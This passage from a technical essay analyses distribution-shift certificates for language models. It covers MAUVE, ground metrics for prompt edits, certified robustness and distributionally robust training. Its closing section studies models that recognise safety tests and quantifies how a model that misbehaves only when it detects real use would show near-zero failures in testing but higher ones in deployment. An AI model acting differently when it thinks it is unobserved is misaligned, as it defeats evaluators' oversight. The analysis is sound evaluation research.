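The study used 192 pairs of training and test data. In the time pairs, the training data includes all prompts up to one month, and the test prompts come from a later month. The user groups differ in how early people joined and how many prompts a day they sent. The regions are nine states and cities, including California, Paris and Tokyo. Fine-tuning three base models on each of 27 training sets gave 81 models. GPT-4o judged whether each model or an "oracle" gave the better reply. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test prompts.

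| What differs | Pairs | MAUVE similarity | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random splits) | 72 | 0.96 | | | |

MAUVE is a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical distributions. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, developed it to compare machine-written text with human text. The calculation has four steps:

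1. A language model turns each text into a vector. Seegmiller and Preum averaged the last-layer activations of the model they were studying.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both samples into groups, so that P and Q become two lists of group frequencies.
3. For each λ between 0 and 1, the analyst forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and computes the KL divergences of P and Q from R. Both are finite because R includes everything that occurs in P or Q.
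4. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c KL(P‖R)) and exp(−c KL(Q‖R)). MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

The constant c in the last step is arbitrary, but the score depends on it. If P and Q have no group in common, the two divergences are −ln λ and −ln(1 − λ), and the curve passes through the points (λᶜ, (1 − λ)ᶜ). The score is the area under this curve, which is 1/2 for c = 1 and 1/252 (about 0.004) for c = 5.

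Pillutla and colleagues call absolute scores "less meaningful" and recommend the method only for comparisons, such as which of two text generators is closer to human writing. The score also depends on the embedding, the clustering and the sample size. It may miss differences between texts shorter than about 256 tokens (word pieces), and many prompts are that short. Even with the embedding, clustering and sample size fixed, the score would not give a safe radius, because clustering, like any sorting into categories, can hide part of the shift.

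### Lost comparisons and failures

The loss rates also differ from failure rates, because they only compare the model's replies with the oracle's. A model can lose 88% of its comparisons without giving one unacceptable reply, if the oracle's replies are slightly better. GPT-4o may pick a winner even when both replies are dangerous. Seegmiller and Preum describe the average loss rate of 73% as a large drop in performance, but two equally good models would often lose to each other too. In the time comparisons, each would lose about 41%, so the older training data raised the loss rate by only about 4 points. The gap is small partly because the oracle's training data come from a pool that includes all the months available to the other model.

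User groups had the smallest shift by MAUVE but almost the same loss rate as regions. The loss and win rates suggest that MAUVE missed much of the difference between groups. When one model is trained on each of two groups, GPT-4o prefers the second group's model on average 87% of the time on that group's prompts, but only 2% of the time on the first group's prompts. This probability differs by 0.85 between the two sets of prompts, so the total variation distance between them must be at least 0.85. For regions, the same calculation gives 0.87.

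This argument assumes that models trained on the same group are interchangeable and that the order of the replies doesn't affect GPT-4o's output. A strong preference for one position would probably have shown up in the time comparisons too, which were nearly even. If the assumptions hold, a total variation ball that covers a change of user group gives a failure-rate bound of at least 85% on average.

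The reason the groups differ so much is less clear. In an exploratory look at 90 pairs of prompts, Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template with small changes. An oracle that has seen a template in training has an advantage on its next variant. But templates probably don't fully explain the difference, because the loss rate varied little across pairs of groups.

### What counts as a small change to a prompt

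A Wasserstein ball needs a ground metric. A useful metric for prompts would place ordinary rewordings close together, since users reword prompts all the time. It would place harmless requests far from harmful ones, because the certificates for altered inputs assume that the correct response stays the same. Every point within reach should also be real text, or the bound will include failures that no user can cause.

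Consider three prompts:

- "How do I stop a dog eating rat poison?"
- "What will keep a dog from eating rat poison?"
- "How do I stop a dog tasting rat poison?"

A chatbot should answer the first two and refuse the third, which asks how to hide the taste.

**Edit distance.** The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. From the original, it is 16 to the rewording and 2 to the harmful request. Counted in whole words, the distances are 5 and 1. A ball large enough to include the harmless rewording therefore also includes the harmful request. Most of the other texts in the ball are misspellings. With 95 printable characters, about 7,300 texts lie within one edit of the original, and hardly any of them are sentences a person would mean to write.

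**Word mover's distance** represents each word by a vector and computes the smallest total distance that the words of one text must move to match those of the other. The rewording moves four of the nine words ("How", "do", "I" and "stop" become "What", "will", "keep" and "from"), and the harmful request moves only "eating" to "tasting". If the analyst drops common words first, the rewording moves only "stop" to "keep", and the words in each pair are related. The metric also ignores word order, so a scrambled copy of a prompt is at distance zero and lies inside even the smallest ball.

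**Sentence embeddings.** An embedding model maps each text to a single vector and is usually trained to place paraphrases close together, so rewording a prompt moves it only a short distance. But the harmful prompt has the same topic and almost the same words as the original, so it may be just as close. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that learn from examples in their prompts, uses a Wasserstein ball around distributions of tasks and describes the distance as suited to perturbations in feature space. For a chatbot, however, most points in the embedding space match no prompt, so failure is undefined there.

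**Internal representations.** The analyst can instead compare the activations that two prompts produce inside the model under test. The harmful prompt will be far from the original only if the model has learned to distinguish hiding a taste from preventing a poisoning. Otherwise the two will be close and the model is likely to answer a request it should refuse, so the metric is least reliable where the analyst most needs it. Its scale is also arbitrary, because in many networks an engineer can halve a layer's activations and double the weights that follow, which halves every distance without changing any reply.

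| Ground metric | Is rewording cheap? | Is a harmful change expensive? | Is every point real text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | No | No | No, mostly misspellings |
| Word mover's distance | Sometimes | No | No, includes scrambled text |
| Sentence embeddings | Usually | Not reliably | No |
| Internal representations | Usually | Only if the model recognizes the harm | No |

An analyst could fix any of these metrics by setting the distance between harmless and harmful requests to infinity. This requires a reliable way to tell them apart, and a developer who had one could use it to refuse the harmful requests.

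Transport distances between whole collections of text have also had mixed results. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in their method with other f-divergences, the rankings of text generators stayed the same, but some versions that used transport distances instead missed expected trends.

### Certificates for edited text

Existing certificates for text cover only small edits and simple models. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual Lipschitz constant assumes inputs are vectors of numbers. For text, edit distance can replace the distance between vectors.

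*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) shows why bound propagation, which works for images, fails for text. If an attacker may replace any character at any position, the upper and lower limits become wide enough to include every text of the same length. Insertions and deletions are worse because they also change the length of the input. Earlier work therefore allowed only replacements from a fixed list, such as synonyms.

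Their own method works with convolutional classifiers, which process a text through a sliding window. It limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two texts and multiplies these limits to get a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Dividing the top class's lead by this constant and rounding down gives a number of edits that cannot change the answer. On AG-News, a task of sorting news items into four topics, the method verified that the classifier's answer stays correct for 38.8% of the items under any single character edit and for 13.9% under any two.

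These figures give a Wasserstein certificate through the margin bound from the ruin example. The evaluator counts the 61.2% of items without a proof as failures. Each of the others needs at least two edits to fail, so an average of 0.1 edits per item can add at most 5 points. The certified upper bound on the failure rate is 66%, compared with a 75% failure rate for guessing among four topics. In this task, a typo rarely changes the correct answer, for example from sports to business.

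Randomly changing the input is an alternative that works for any model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the resulting certificates as knapsack problems. The evaluator knows how often the model fails on random variants of the original prompt, but not which variants fail. In the worst case, the failures fall on the variants whose probability increases by the largest factor when the prompt is changed. The calculation therefore assigns failures to those variants first, until it reaches the known failure rate, much as one would fill a knapsack with the items worth most per kilogram.

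One kind of noise hides each word of a prompt with probability β before the model reads it. If two prompts of equal length differ in k words, their random variants look the same only when all k words are hidden, so the total variation between them is 1 − βᵏ. By the same argument as for noisy images, a shift that replaces an average of δ words per prompt raises the failure rate by at most 1 − β^δ. For δ = 0.1, this limit is 6.7 percentage points when half of the words are hidden and 1.0 when 90% are. But hiding 90% of the words makes the model less useful to the user, because it then sees on average less than one word of the question about the dog.

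The 2025 paper also derives limits, called the Human Bound and the Bayesian Bound, on what any certificate of this kind can guarantee when the changes can alter critical information, however good the proof. In the dog example, that information is a single word, and a reader who can't see whether it is "eating" or "tasting" can't know whether to answer.

### Divergence balls in training

Re-weighting prompts avoids the need for a ground metric. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness to new distributions as requiring the model to give a correct answer or an "I don't know" response whenever the new distribution is within a distance η of the old one. The definition doesn't specify the distance measure or the value of η. Two recent methods set a radius and train or search against the distributions within it,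 but neither produces a certificate.

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for an instruction wording that makes ChatGPT do well on a task. A smaller model proposes instructions, ChatGPT carries them out on 20 validation examples, and an optimizer uses the scores to pick the next proposals. Li scores each instruction by its worst case over a ball of distributions of radius 0.1 and gives no reason for that value. The method section describes a KL ball, but the implementation uses a Wasserstein ball.

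The ball, whether KL or Wasserstein, contains only different weightings of the existing tasks, so it excludes new tasks and new phrasings of old ones. Each round of the search uses two tasks. If the two tasks start with equal weights, a KL radius of 0.1 lets the adversary raise one task's weight to 72%, while a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows only 60% if the tasks are one unit apart.

Mean accuracy across 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks and fell on 6. For one of the tasks, rewriting informal text in a formal style, the abstract gives an increase from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but the results section gives 63% and 68%.

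*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the idea during training. It modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce replies that people prefer. The method cuts each reply into at most eight spans, mostly at words the model was unsure of, and gives more weight to spans with a high training loss. The radius is 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-square. If a tenth of the spans have the highest loss, their combined weight can rise to 14.5% with the KL ball and 19.5% with the chi-square ball.

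The theorems are correct for the spans in one training batch but don't cover prompts outside it. The loss measures how the next update should change the model, not whether a reply is wrong. Compared with the same training method without the ball, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by up to 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning matched the KL version's LiveCodeBench score, so the ball may not have produced the gain. On HumanEval, another programming test, the KL version lost 2.4 points.

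A certificate has to hold for every distribution in the ball, including those made up of the tasks that got worse, but average scores only show how a model does on a few chosen distributions. A higher average still improves the bound computed from it, because it lowers p. If an evaluator pools the 32 tasks and applies the two-outcome KL formula with a radius of 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is 49% for the original instructions and 45% for Li's, before any allowance for sampling error.

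### Models that recognize a test

All of these shifts come from users. Another comes from evaluators, whose prompts differ from real traffic in ways that models can often detect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of safety and capability tests from 333 transcripts of real use. It reports each model's AUC, which measures how well the model ranked test transcripts above real ones.

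The lower limit on total variation that an AUC gave for the market data has a short derivation. For any cutoff, let u be the share of real transcripts that the model takes for tests, and t the share of tests that it recognizes. The difference t − u can't exceed the total variation T. Plotted against u, the curve of t therefore lies below the line u + T, and it also can't go above 1. The area under these two limits is 1 − (1 − T)²/2, so the AUC is at most that. Solving for T gives

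TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

| Measurement | AUC | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 12 models | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Highest of the 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with questions chosen for it | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Best result on agent transcripts in a 2025 study | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Any total variation ball around the tests that is large enough to include real use therefore gives a failure-rate bound of at least 53%, or about 49% after allowing for sampling error in the AUC. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company, so later releases may score higher still. The 2025 figure comes from an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues. Agents produce long transcripts, which give a model more clues as differences add up over many steps.

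Part of the measured distance comes from how Li and colleagues assembled the collection. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts and 56% of the real ones, so labelling every chat a test already gives a total variation of 0.20. The real transcripts come from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Every judging model also rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than other transcripts. The AUC still gives a valid lower bound on the distance between these two collections, but not necessarily on the distance between a given developer's tests and its users' traffic.

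A model that can recognize a test when asked is more dangerous only if it acts on that ability. A simple calculation shows the possible harm if it does. Suppose the strength of the signs of real use is normally distributed in both tests and deployment, with the same spread but with means far enough apart for an AUC of 0.89. If the model misbehaves only when the signs are stronger than in 99.99% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.01%, but its failure rate in deployment is 2.4%.

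The balls that were just large enough for the tenfold rise in dosage prompts don't contain this shift. At a measured failure rate of 0.01%, their density ratio and chi-square bounds were both below 1%, which is too low for this shift. The KL bound of 3.0% still holds, but only because it was loose. The KL divergence of this shift is 1.5 nats, ten times the radius of the earlier KL ball, and a ball large enough to contain the shift gives a bound of 22%.

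Developers often look for signs in a model's writing that it is aware of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreak prompts. The report notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Similar rates therefore put no upper limit on the distance between the evaluation and deployment distributions.

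*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear rule applied to a model's activations could separate 200 WildChat prompts from 200 test prompts, even though models rarely mentioned the test in their replies. This worked in models of different sizes and designs, though not at every layer. The separation was present before fine-tuning and became clearer after it.

Evaluators can bring the two distributions closer by drawing test prompts from real traffic, but this doesn't work for every risk. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the test environment, such as an unrealistic file system, from clues in the task itself. Better engineering can remove the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models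 probably don't yet perform in real use. Ordinary traffic contains few or no such tasks to sample, and their appearance in a prompt is good evidence of a test.
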